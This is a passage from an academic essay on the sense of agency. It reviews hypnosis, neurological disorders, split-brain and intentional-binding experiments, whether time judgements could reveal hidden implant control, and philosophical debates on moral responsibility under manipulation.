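The best-controlled evidence on invented reasons involves a suggested feeling rather than a suggested action. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, told highly suggestible people that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, and would not remember being told. The word was "take" for half the groups and "often" for the other half. Participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, supposedly for a different study, and rated how wrong each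 act was from 0 to 100. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one containing "take" and the other "often". The researchers analysed data only from people who had forgotten the suggestion.

In the first experiment, these 45 people rated the acts at 74 on average when the story contained their word and 65 when it did not. In the second, with 63 people, the averages were 73 and 70. Wheatley and Haidt also added a story in which nobody did anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, either "tries to take" or "often picks" discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. People rated his behaviour at 14 with their word and 3 without it. Some looked for a justification. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something," and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob".

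The design leaves little doubt that the suggestion caused the harsher ratings, because participants rated the same story differently depending on which word they had been given. It is less clear what the invented reasons show. Wheatley and Haidt quote a few of them but do not count them, and an average rating of 14 out of 100 means that most people still saw little wrong with Dan. They also had no comparison group pretending to be hypnotized. One participant who remembered the suggestion wrote, "I would wonder why and then make up a reason to be disgusted." That participant apparently didn't believe the reason, so this was not confabulation.

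Forgetting alone may lead people to produce false memories. In *A Hypnotic Analogue of Clinical Confabulation*, researchers suggested to students that they had forgotten everything since starting university. Students given only this suggestion produced more false memories than those also instructed to fill the gaps.

People vary greatly in how they respond to such suggestions. Barnier and McConkey (1998), in *Post-Hypnotic Suggestion, Amnesia, and Hypnotisability*, analysed the scores of 4,753 Australian students on a standard test and found that acting on a posthypnotic suggestion was one of the harder items. Even in Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment, 19 of the 64 highly suggestible participants remembered what they were supposed to forget. People like Moll's patient, who carry out an elaborate instruction without knowing where it came from, are probably rare.

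### Errors that come from illness or injury

Some patients make similar mistakes without any suggestion. The conditions below differ in what the patient gets wrong.

| Condition | What happens | What the person reports | Error about who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotic involuntariness | She moves her arm | The arm moved by itself | False negative |
| Delusions of control | She moves, usually as she meant to | Someone else made the movement | False negative |
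| Anarchic hand | One hand does something purposeful that she did not want | The hand did it, and she did not | False negative, if the movement counts as her action |
| Unawareness of paralysis | Her arm stays still | She moved it | False positive |
| Forgotten suggestion | She does what the hypnotist suggested | It was her own idea | None, but she is wrong about the cause |
| Split brain | She acts on something that only one half of her brain saw | She gives a different reason | None, but she is wrong about the reason |

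### Movements that patients disown

Haggard describes patients with anarchic hand, who have damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. One hand responds to nearby objects, and they experience its movements as involuntary. The neurologist Sergio Della Sala describes going out to dinner with a patient known as GP and her family. To GP's dismay, her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. Later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her again, it grabbed her brother's ice cream.

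GP knew that the hand was hers, so she had kept the sense of ownership but lost the sense of agency. The simple comparator model does not easily explain this loss. Picking up a fish bone takes a well-aimed motor command, and if her brain copied that command as usual, the feedback would have matched the prediction. But the movement did not match anything GP wanted, so her case fits better with the view of Schreiner and colleagues that people compare what happens with their goals.

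Whether GP was mistaken depends on what counts as her action. Her own brain moved the hand, with no outside cause, and if that is enough to make the action hers, her feeling that it wasn't was a false negative. But if an action is hers only when it serves one of her intentions, she was right to disown it, and her sense of agency was working well. The depressed woman who tore up paper during brain stimulation raised a similar question, but the current had given her a wish to tear things, whereas GP had no wish to eat fish bones.

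In delusions of control, which are most common in schizophrenia, the movement usually does serve the person's intention. In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a typist who said her fingers picked up the pen but she did not control them. "What they do is nothing to do with me," she said. She believed she was a puppet moved by cosmic strings.

A faulty prediction might explain part of this. In 2000, Blakemore and colleagues compared how people experienced a touch they produced on their own palm with how they experienced the same touch from an experimenter. Healthy people found their own touch weaker and less ticklish. Patients who heard voices or felt controlled by outside forces found the two about equally strong, as if their brains had failed to predict the touch they were producing. But a failed prediction would only make a movement feel strange, which doesn't explain why the typist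 believed in cosmic strings instead of concluding that something was wrong with her nerves.

Such patients also sometimes claim actions that are not their own. Those in Daprati's experiment often mistook a stranger's hand for their own, and Haggard notes that some patients with psychosis believe, more rarely, that their thoughts control events they do not affect. Some of them may be poor at distinguishing their own actions from other people's, which would lead them both to disown their own actions and to claim those of others.

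In a delusion of control, a person can have a vivid experience of being controlled when nothing outside her is controlling her. Nobody was moving the typist's fingers, so we cannot learn from her account what it is like when somebody does. Outside control can also occur without the experience, as it did in Fornia's patients, who went on saying "OK" while a current held their hand still. A person's feeling of being controlled, or of being in control, is therefore not proof that she is.

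This also limits the earlier conclusion that lacking the feeling of authorship is stronger evidence of outside control than having it is evidence of freedom. That conclusion holds only for people who seldom lack the feeling when they act for themselves. If, to use invented figures, the typist lacked the feeling in 40% of her own movements and in 40% of movements that something else controlled, its absence would not be evidence of outside control.

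### Movements that never happened

A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse the left side of the body, and some patients insist for days or longer that they can still move it. When a doctor asks such a patient to raise her left arm, she may give a false positive about the whole action, saying she has raised the arm while it lies beside her.

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues published an experiment in 2008 that tested where the mistake comes from. They studied four patients who denied their paralysis and four who did not, and placed a realistic rubber hand where the patient would take it for her own left hand. They either asked the patient to raise her hand, told her an experimenter would raise it, or told her to expect no movement. The rubber hand then either moved or stayed still, and the patient said whether it had moved.

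Patients who denied their paralysis were more likely to report that a motionless hand had moved when they had tried to move it themselves than when they expected the experimenter to move it. Poor attention to the left side, which is common after such strokes, would have affected both conditions. So would a general wish to believe that the arm was healthy, unless the wish was stronger when the patients were trying to use it. The best explanation is that the patients took their intention to move as evidence that they had moved, and did not correct this belief based on what they saw.

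This experiment had only four patients in each group, so it cannot show how often people who deny their paralysis make the mistake for this reason. The question was also about movement rather than authorship, although a patient who has just tried to raise her hand and thinks it rose will presumably think she raised it. Still, the results agree with those from Fornia's patients.

### Explanations from half a brain

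Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, a picture shown briefly on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, which mainly controls the left hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a young man known as PS and, at the same time, a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. He then picked a chicken from a set of cards with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When he was asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

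The speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, but it could see the shovel card and the claw, so PS gave a false reason that connected them. He was still right that he had picked the shovel, and he had a good reason for picking it, but that reason was in the hemisphere that could not put it into words.

PS did not disown his left hand, even though the talking half of his brain had probably not sent it the command, but GP did disown hers. One difference is that PS had agreed to pick out cards and his hand did so, whereas GP's hand did things that embarrassed her. People may be more likely to explain an unplanned movement when it suits what they are doing, and to disown it when it doesn't. Evidence from two patients with different kinds of brain damage cannot establish this, but the idea is consistent with what healthy people did when a machine helped or hindered them.

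### How far the findings apply to other people

These cases show which mistakes are possible, but not how often healthy people make them, because researchers selected patients who had made them. Brain damage also seldom affects only one process. It takes a stroke to make someone believe that a motionless arm is waving, which suggests that a healthy brain usually detects an error that large.

Milder versions occur outside hospitals. Eckstein and colleagues cite an international survey of 31,261 people without a psychotic illness, in which 0.3% reported that something had controlled their mind or made them passive at some time in their lives. The survey does not show what those people had felt.

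The results from hypnosis are also hard to apply to people in general because, as Lush and colleagues warn, highly suggestible people are a very select group. They may differ from other people in how well they know their own intentions. Lush and Dienes report that when people were asked when they had intended to move, highly suggestible people gave the latest times, on average after the movement itself, and the least suggestible gave the earliest. In another experiment, highly suggestible people's sense of agency changed less than other people's when their control was disrupted, so they might also be worse at noticing real interference.

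Suggestibility is a stable trait, but it isn't completely fixed. Lush and Dienes report that it rose when researchers disrupted part of the frontal lobes with magnetic pulses and when they gave people alcohol.

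## Intentional binding: can judgements of time reveal who acted?

In intentional binding, people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Researchers use it partly because they can measure it without asking people about agency. If binding occurred only when a person had started the action herself, its absence might reveal outside control that she had not noticed.

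### The clock method

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced the measure in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Their nine participants judged times with the same kind of clock that the man with the implant later watched. In one block of 40 trials, participants timed key presses that they made whenever they liked, and in another they timed a tone. The researchers needed these blocks as baselines because people misjudge the time of even a single event. On average, participants judged a press on its own to be 6 milliseconds later than it was, and a tone on its own to be 15 milliseconds later.

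In the next blocks, each press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later, and people judged when either the press or the tone occurred. They placed the press 21 milliseconds late, 15 milliseconds later than at baseline. They placed the tone 31 milliseconds early, 46 milliseconds earlier than at baseline.

For comparison, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the person's hand twitch at a random moment, and the tone followed 250 milliseconds after the pulse. In a control condition, a pulse further back on the head produced a click but no twitch. The researchers also measured baselines for the twitch and the click.

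| First event | Shift of the first event | Shift of the tone | Interval implied by the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 250 − 15 − 46 = 189 ms |
| Twitch caused by the pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 250 + 27 + 31 = 308 ms |
| Click only | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 250 + 7 − 8 = 249 ms |

The perceived times of a voluntary press and its tone therefore moved 61 milliseconds closer together, while those of a twitch and its tone moved 58 milliseconds further apart. Haggard and his colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for binding intentional actions to their effects. They speculated that the opposite shift helps people separate events they could not have caused.

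These figures depend heavily on the baselines. Without baseline correction, the reported times put the press and its tone 198 milliseconds apart (250 − 21 − 31). They put the twitch and its tone 240 apart (250 − 56 + 46), because people placed the twitch 56 milliseconds late and the tone 46 late. So on average, people did not report the twitch and tone as further apart than they really were. The figure of 308 comes from correcting for the baseline, in which people placed a twitch on its own 83 milliseconds late. Correcting for such errors is reasonable, but 308 milliseconds is a calculated interval, not one that people reported.

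The twitches differed from the presses in ways other than the lack of an intention. People knew when they were about to press, but they could not predict when the pulse would come. Since the machine produced both the twitch and the tone, they had no reason to think that the twitch had caused the tone.

A second experiment, with 12 students, showed that binding of the tone depends on how long and how predictable the delay is. All the presses were voluntary, and the tone followed after 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the press by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds respectively. When the delays came in random order, it shifted towards the press by 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and slightly away from it at the other two. Binding of the tone can therefore disappear even when the action is voluntary.

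### Prediction and reconstruction

Binding has two parts. Action binding is the shift in the perceived time of an action towards its effect, and outcome binding is the shift in the perceived time of the effect towards the action. In the first experiment, action binding was 15 milliseconds and outcome binding was 46 milliseconds. Researchers have used action binding to test whether people predict the time of an action's effect or reconstruct events afterwards.

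In *Awareness of action*, Moore and Haggard found evidence of both. *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore and Obhi, 2012) reports that the tone followed 75% of presses in one condition and 50% in the other, so it was less predictable in the second but not rare. The effect of expectation was also short-lived. On trials without a tone, the judged time of the press shifted reliably only if the previous trial had included one.

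The predictive part seems to depend on the person's own movement. In another experiment that Moore and Obhi describe, people judged their voluntary presses to have happened later when the chance of a tone was 80% than when it was 20%. The chance of a tone made no significant difference to their judgements when something else moved the finger.

Reconstruction can also affect when the intention seems to have occurred. In an experiment published in 2007, people made a simple movement whenever they liked, and researchers applied a magnetic pulse over an area just in front of the supplementary motor area, either immediately after the movement or 200 milliseconds later. With both timings, people judged that their intention had come earlier, and their movement later, than they otherwise would have. In control tests, the effect was limited in time and depended on where the pulse was applied.

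The pulse came too late to change the intention or the movement, so it must have changed how people's brains worked out the times. This makes it more plausible that the man with the implant was partly inferring when he had intended to move. It also means that interference after an action can alter someone's report of when they decided to act, so the report is not a direct record of the decision.

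### Whether binding needs an intention

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 published studies, provides the broadest support for a link between intentional binding and voluntary action. It found modest action binding and large outcome binding, and both were stronger when actions were more voluntary. Outcome binding also varied with the delay between action and effect, with whether the effect was pleasant, and with whether people saw, heard or felt it.

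The same paper combined 48 brain-imaging studies of agency and identified a network, including the cerebellum and the premotor cortex, that responds to voluntary action. But those studies measured agency in ways other than intentional binding, so the idea that this network produces binding is still a proposal.

The meta-analysis makes it hard to dismiss the difference between voluntary and involuntary actions as a fluke, but it does not establish what causes that difference. A voluntary action usually differs from the comparison in several ways at once. The person knows when it will happen, feels herself move and believes that she caused the effect. If most of the 75 studies share these differences, combining them does not show which one is responsible.

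Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tried to remove the intentional action by using virtual reality. One of the team describes the experiment in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). People wore a headset and saw a virtual hand and a button. Sometimes they pressed the button and the virtual hand moved with their own, sometimes they kept still and watched the virtual hand press it, and sometimes the button went down by itself. They felt a vibration on the finger when either hand pressed the button, and a tone followed. They then estimated the interval between the press and the tone, instead of using a clock.

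People judged the interval to be equally short whether they had pressed the button or only watched the hand press it, and shorter in both cases than when the button moved by itself. The team concluded that the brain perceives events as closer together in time when it takes them to be causally related, and that this does not require an intention to act.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the experiment three times, with 26 people each time, and got a different result. Every time, people judged the interval to be shorter when they had pressed the button themselves. In the first experiment, each interval had its own block, because judgements of mixed intervals tend to drift towards the average, which can hide small differences. In the second, they mixed the intervals as Suzuki had done. In the third, they also recorded each person's own hand movements and played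 these back, in case people had found it hard to predict a stranger's movements.

The reason for the disagreement is unclear. Presenting the intervals in blocks did not measurably reduce the drift towards the average, so this does not explain the disagreement. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspect that Suzuki's cameras tracked the hand less precisely than their own handheld controllers, but they did not test this. Even three clear results could not show that the intention made the difference, because a person also feels her arm move when she presses a button, but not when she watches a virtual hand.

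In *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the intention. In the first experiment, 43 people either pressed a key themselves or let an experimenter push their finger onto it. In both cases, a cross disappeared from the screen shortly beforehand, so they knew roughly when the press would come. In a third condition, they only heard two tones. The second experiment, with another 43 people, replaced the tone that followed the press with a virtual light bulb that lit up.

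| Experiment | Person pressed | Comparison movement | No hand movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiesing and Zimmermann 1 | 271 ms | 335 ms (virtual hand) | 308 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann 2 | 315 ms | 351 ms (virtual hand) | 346 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann 3 | 378 ms | 410 ms (virtual hand) | 411 ms |
| Kong and colleagues 1 (tone) | 287 ms | 303 ms (experimenter pushed the finger) | 336 ms |
| Kong and colleagues 2 (light) | 245 ms | 238 ms (experimenter pushed the finger) | 274 ms |

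The figures are people's average estimates. The true intervals averaged 467 milliseconds in the first three experiments and 450 in the other two.

Kong and colleagues analysed their results with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A value above 3 counts as substantial evidence for an effect, and a value below one third counts as substantial evidence against it. For the difference between pressing and being pushed, the Bayes factor was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light, which is evidence against a difference. With the light, people judged the interval to be shorter when the experimenter pushed their finger than when they saw only the bulb, so binding occurred without any intention to press.

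These Bayes factors depend on the effect size the researchers expected, which they based on a difference of 122.5 milliseconds, the largest in an earlier study. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of intention than against a small one. The experimenter pushed the finger by hand, and a technical fault changed the timing of the two-tone condition for 12 people. But even with the cue, the pushes can't have been quite as predictable as the person's own presses. If predictability increases binding, the voluntary presses should have shown more of it, and the researchers still didn't find a reliable difference.

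The paper reviews other experiments that support the same conclusion. In 2015, Buehner repeated the original clock experiment but replaced the magnetic twitch with a machine that pushed the person's finger down on the key. Binding was weaker than for voluntary presses, but it did not reverse. In 2019, Kirsch and colleagues made involuntary movements as predictable as voluntary ones, and the difference in clock judgements between the two disappeared.

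### Binding as a belief about causes

If binding does not require an intention, something else must make the two events seem closer in time. In *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020) propose that binding comes from believing that one event caused the other. People expect causes and effects to be close together in time, which affects how they judge the interval. This would explain why binding also occurs when people watch someone else, or a machine, press a button.

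The theory has to explain why binding is often stronger for voluntary actions. There may be two mechanisms, one for causal belief and one for agency, and a voluntary action may engage both. Hoerl and colleagues prefer a single mechanism, because acting can itself strengthen a belief about causes. Suppose a woman presses a key whenever she chooses and hears a tone each time. She can be fairly sure that the key produces the tone, since something else would be unlikely to keep sounding it at the moments she chose. If she only watches the key go down, a hidden timer might be both moving the key and sounding the tone.

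This account explains a lot with one mechanism, but it is hard to test against the older view because nearly everything that makes an action more voluntary also makes the person more certain that she caused its effect. The best tests would vary the intention while holding causal belief constant. Kong's experiment comes close, since the key produced the tone or the light no matter who pressed it.

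In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) give more weight to how well people can predict a movement. In their experiment, people used a motorised arm to move a cursor onto a virtual button, which produced a tone. They controlled the cursor alone, with a computer or with another person. When two people shared the cursor, it stayed at the midpoint between their positions, and each felt a pull towards the other's position.

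Binding did not differ reliably with the type of partner. Within the human pairs, people who reported more agency also showed more binding, and the difference corresponded to who led and who followed. The researchers suggest that the leader could predict the shared movement better. They found no such relationship when people worked with the computer. Participants rated their agency only once for each condition, at the end of the session, so we cannot tell whether agency and binding varied together from one press to the next.

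### Whether binding agrees with what people say

Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, compared binding with people's own reports after every trial. They recruited 70 healthy adults, half for each of two experiments. Participants wore a headset and either pressed a button to switch on a virtual light bulb or had their finger moved for them. The bulb lit up 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds later. Participants estimated the delay and rated how responsible they felt for the light.

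In the first experiment, the virtual hands stayed still. People gave clearly higher ratings when they had pressed the button themselves, but the researchers found no binding. In the second, the virtual hands moved with the real ones. Ratings were again higher for active presses than for passive ones, and binding appeared, but only at the 200-millisecond delay.

Mariano and colleagues suggest that Kong's light-bulb experiment failed to find binding because virtual reality gave people too little information about their movements. Their own results fit this idea, but they don't establish binding as a general measure of agency, because it failed to detect a difference that people reported easily in one experiment and at two of the three delays in the other. It was also easy for people to give accurate ratings, since the colour of the bulb's base told them beforehand whether to press and they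 therefore always knew who was acting. The experiment doesn't show that ratings would do better than binding when somebody else's control is hidden.

The two measures give different results in other experiments too. Suzuki's team found that people felt more agency when they pressed the virtual button than when they watched the hand do it, although binding was the same. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found the reverse mismatch in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. People who gave a computer a specific instruction with a meaningful result judged that they had caused the result, but their time estimates showed no binding.

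Such results might mean that binding detects a faint feeling of control that people cannot describe. Hoerl and colleagues note that many researchers think of the feeling of control this way, as a background feeling that slips away when people try to attend to it. But this interpretation makes the measure very hard to check, because agreement between binding and reports counts as support, and any disagreement can be explained by saying that people failed to report the feeling. To show that binding measures agency, researchers would need evidence of the feeling that depends on neither reports nor binding.

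*Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall that is more useful here, because it deceived people about who had caused an effect. People tapped a touchpad to produce a tone and believed that a partner behind a curtain, either a person or a computer, could also produce it. In fact, the participant produced every tone. People's beliefs about who had produced each tone followed the false feedback they received. When the partner was a computer, they showed no binding even on trials where they rightly believed that the tone was theirs. Both people's reports and binding therefore failed to identify the real cause.

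Binding can also occur without an action. Cai (2024) had people control a virtual hand and then watch it move without their control. Binding increased while they were only watching. Treating binding as proof of action would therefore mean attributing movements to these people that they did not make.

### Testing one person for hidden control

If a doctor suspects that an implant sometimes moves a patient's finger without the patient noticing, the doctor could ask the patient to press a key while watching a clock. The doctor could then look for presses with little or no binding.

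Whether binding could reveal hidden control depends partly on what produces it. If it comes from a belief about causes, hidden control should leave it intact, because a patient who thinks she pressed the key will also think she caused the tone. If binding requires an intention, the test might detect a movement that she never intended. But it would miss an implant that changed what she chose to do, because she would form an intention and carry it out as usual.

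Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, makes a similar point about magicians who steer a spectator towards a particular card while she feels that she chose freely. Binding concerns the link between picking up the card and what follows, but the magician interferes with the earlier link between the spectator and her choice. Toida proposes calling this earlier link "authorship binding" but offers no way to measure it.

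Even for movements that the implant produces directly, a single judgement of time would be very weak evidence of who acted. In the 2002 experiment, people placed the tone an average of 31 milliseconds early after a voluntary press and 46 milliseconds late after a twitch, but their judgements varied widely from trial to trial, with standard deviations of 71 and 89 milliseconds respectively. If the doctor put the cut-off halfway between the two averages, and the errors followed a normal curve, she would catch about 67% of the twitches and wrongly flag about 29% of the voluntary presses. If the implant caused one press in 1,000, it would have caused only about 0.2% of the presses she flagged.

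Averaging many judgements reduces this noise, but it also mixes the controlled presses with the others. With 40 judgements in each of the four conditions, one person's total binding would have a standard error of about 21 milliseconds. That is precise enough to distinguish a session of voluntary presses (61 milliseconds closer) from a session of twitches (58 milliseconds further apart). But if the implant caused one press in ten, total binding would fall only from 61 to about 49 milliseconds, a change well within the error.

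These calculations overstate how well time judgements can reveal who acted, because magnetic twitches differ from voluntary presses much more than other involuntary movements do. In Kong's second experiment, the average estimate was slightly shorter when the experimenter pushed the finger. If the averages are the same, more trials will not help to show who acted.

The doctor would also have no established cut-off. Under nearly the same conditions, with a fixed delay of 250 milliseconds, the judged time of the tone shifted by 46 milliseconds in Haggard and colleagues' first group and by 97 in their second. In the hypnosis experiment by Lush and colleagues, which used the same delay, it shifted by 51 or 84 milliseconds when an experimenter pulled the finger onto the key. Using a cut-off based on the first group's voluntary presses, the doctor would have classed those pulled movements as voluntary.

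Changing the method does not solve this. Wiesing and Zimmermann report a 2022 finding that people's binding scores on the clock task did not correlate with their scores when they estimated intervals directly. A patient might therefore seem to be in control on one test and not on the other. Direct estimates also vary widely between people. In Kong's first experiment, the standard deviation of people's average estimates was about 125 milliseconds, while the difference in estimates between pressing and being pushed was 17 milliseconds.

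The doctor could instead compare the patient's presses with one another, but the doctor would first need some presses that the implant was known not to have caused. Even then, a drop in binding could have other explanations. Binding also falls when people press the key themselves but the delay becomes longer or less predictable, they are acting on orders, or a hypnotic suggestion makes the press feel involuntary.

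To validate a test, researchers would have to cause some of people's movements secretly and at random, and check that they had not noticed. They would then set a cut-off using one group and measure how often it was right in another. The experiments on binding have mostly compared movements that people knew were their own with movements they knew were not. A 2003 experiment by Haggard and Clark, which Moore and Obhi describe, comes closest to the right design. When people were about to press a key, a magnetic pulse sometimes triggered the same movement. This weakened binding on average, as it should if binding can reveal who acted. But people easily feel a sudden twitch, so they probably knew when the pulse had moved them.

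The clock task also works only for simple movements that have an immediate effect and that a person can repeat dozens of times. It can't be used on an action that is already over, such as signing a letter last week. To find out whether the implant moves the patient's finger, the doctor would do better to record when the implant is active, or to switch it on and off at random and see whether the movements change.

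## Moral responsibility for actions controlled without the agent's knowledge

Even if a doctor's records proved that an implant had moved a patient's finger, whether to blame her for what the finger did would still depend on what makes a person responsible. In *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues, the philosopher Derk Pereboom uses the term "basic desert" for the kind of responsibility that philosophers mostly argue about. A person who is responsible in this sense for a wrong act deserves blame just because she did it understanding that it was wrong, whether or not blaming her would do any good.

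### Feeling responsible and being responsible

A person can feel that they did something without being responsible for it. Most of Bashford and Mehring's volunteers reported controlling a virtual hand that closed at random. If the hand had crushed somebody's glasses, these volunteers might have felt guilty, even though a random program would have caused the damage.

The feeling does not seem necessary for responsibility either, although *From Freedom From to Freedom To* notes that people often treat it as what separates an agent from a mere physical cause. A clerk who stamps her two-hundredth visa refusal of the day may feel almost nothing as she does it. But she has read the file, knows what the refusal will mean and could stop, so she is as responsible for this refusal as for the first.

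Causing something by wanting it is also not enough to make a person responsible for it. The same article describes a hypothetical case in which Bill hides in a tree to shoot Joe. Wanting to kill Joe makes Bill so nervous that he trembles, falls out of the tree and shoots Joe by mistake. We can blame Bill for the ambush, but he did not control the shot. Something similar could happen if an implant detected that a patient wanted to hit someone and made her arm swing out.

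Responsibility seems to require control over one's actions and some understanding of what one is doing. Whether outside interference removes either depends on which of the four points it affects. Suppose a housing official signs an order evicting a family in January, and someone has secretly interfered.

If a machine closed an official's fingers round a pen and wrote her name on an order, she did not sign it, even if she believes she did. Delgado's patient was likewise not to blame when his hand tore the magazine pages. The official could still become responsible later if she read the order the next morning and let it stand.

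If someone falsifies what an agent sees, so that she thinks she is signing an order for repairs, she still signs, but she does not know what she is signing. Her ignorance excuses her unless she ought to have checked. People in the false-feedback experiments rarely guessed that they were being deceived, so it would be harsh to say that she should have guessed.

Responsibility is harder to judge when outside control only biases a choice. Suppose an agent has to evict one of two families, has equally good grounds for choosing either, and evicts the Browns after a magnetic pulse biases her towards them. She knowingly evicted a family and would have evicted one anyway, so the pulse does not excuse the eviction. It only helps to explain why she chose the Browns. If she could have evicted nobody and the pulse made her more likely to evict someone, it contributed to the wrong itself, but she could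 still have refused.

Unnoticed influences of this kind also occur without magnets. Shepherd describes an experiment in which people sitting alone thought they were talking to other students, one of whom said he was about to have a seizure and began to choke. The voice was a recording. Of those who believed nobody else was near, 85% got up to help before the recording ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was nearby and 31% of those who believed five were. Shepherd finds such results harder to dismiss as a threat to responsibility than Wegner's. Still, everyone who stayed seated had heard someone choking and was able to stand up. Staying seated was therefore still something they did, though the influence may reduce how much we blame them.

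Philosophers disagree most about implanted motives. Suppose someone secretly gave the official a lasting contempt for poor tenants, and she then read the order, weighed the reasons as she now saw them, and signed. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes a milder case. A professor has neuroscientists brainwash a student, Beth, so that she cares more about her studies and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip, but she considers both options and decides to study. She deliberates and acts as people normally do, and only the origin of her values is unusual.

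### A controller who never steps in

In a famous example from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the secret controller never controls anything, though the example seems to show that such a controller makes no difference to responsibility. Frankfurt used it to attack the principle that a person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. People naturally appeal to this principle when they make everyday excuses such as "I had no choice", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020).

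In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed.

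Robert Kane and David Widerker object that the example relies on the twitch that Black reads as a sign of what Jones will decide. If the twitch, or whatever causes it, makes the decision inevitable, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise after the twitch. Pereboom answers with a man called Joe, who is thinking of cheating on his taxes. Joe could decide against it only if he first paid a certain amount of attention to moral reasons, and a hidden device would make him cheat if he did. He never pays that much attention, and he cheats on his own, without the device acting. Nothing determined that he would pay so little attention, but he had no alternative that he could have known would spare him blame.

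Even if this answer works, it shows only that Joe and Jones are responsible when nobody interferes. It does not show whether Jones would be responsible if Black had manipulated his brain. Frankfurt distinguishes his example from hypnotic suggestion and inner compulsion, where the circumstances that make the act unavoidable also cause it. He proposes that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

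Another of Frankfurt's examples is closer to the muscle stimulation experiments. A different Jones decides to do something, but then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He is so frightened that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt says this man may be fully responsible for his decision, but hardly for his action, because the decision played no part in it. The same reasoning would apply if the official had decided to sign and a current moved her hand a moment before she would have moved it herself. We could blame her for deciding to evict the family, but the machine would have caused the signature.

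### Professor Plum and Ernie

Two arguments against compatibilism involve a controller who interferes. Compatibilism is the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. In Pereboom's argument, Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal advantage. In every version, Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, on a desire that he wants to act on and could resist, and he would have held back if he had known that the consequences for himself would be much worse.

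1. Neuroscientists created Plum and can manipulate him by something like radio. They press buttons just before he starts to reason, which makes his reasoning selfish, and he decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and as a result he makes the same decision.
3. Plum's home and community trained him to be equally selfish when he was too young to prevent it.
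4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world and is just as selfish.
5. Plum is intuitively not responsible in the first case, and no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible.
6. The best explanation is that factors beyond his control determined what he did. That is also true in the fourth case, so nobody in a deterministic world is responsible.

The philosopher Alfred Mele's zygote argument moves the interference back to before birth. The goddess Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in 30 years, so she assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up sane, well informed and self-controlled, and he brings about the event after careful thought. Fischer quotes Mele's reasoning in *The Zygote Argument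 remixed*:

1. Because of the way his zygote was produced in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free or responsible for anything.
2. No significant difference exists, as far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, between the way his zygote came about and the way any normal zygote does in such a universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first step.

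Both arguments start from the intuition that the manipulated person is innocent and use it to reach a conclusion about everyone else. They therefore give little independent reason to excuse the official with the implanted contempt, though they show what we may have to accept about ordinary people if we excuse her.

### Accepting that the manipulated person is responsible

One reply is that Plum and Ernie are responsible after all. De Marco and Cyr explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* how the philosopher Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. McKenna starts with the ordinary Plum of the fourth case. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should be undecided about whether he is. If no relevant difference separates the cases, she should also be undecided about the Plum whom the neuroscientists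 manipulate.

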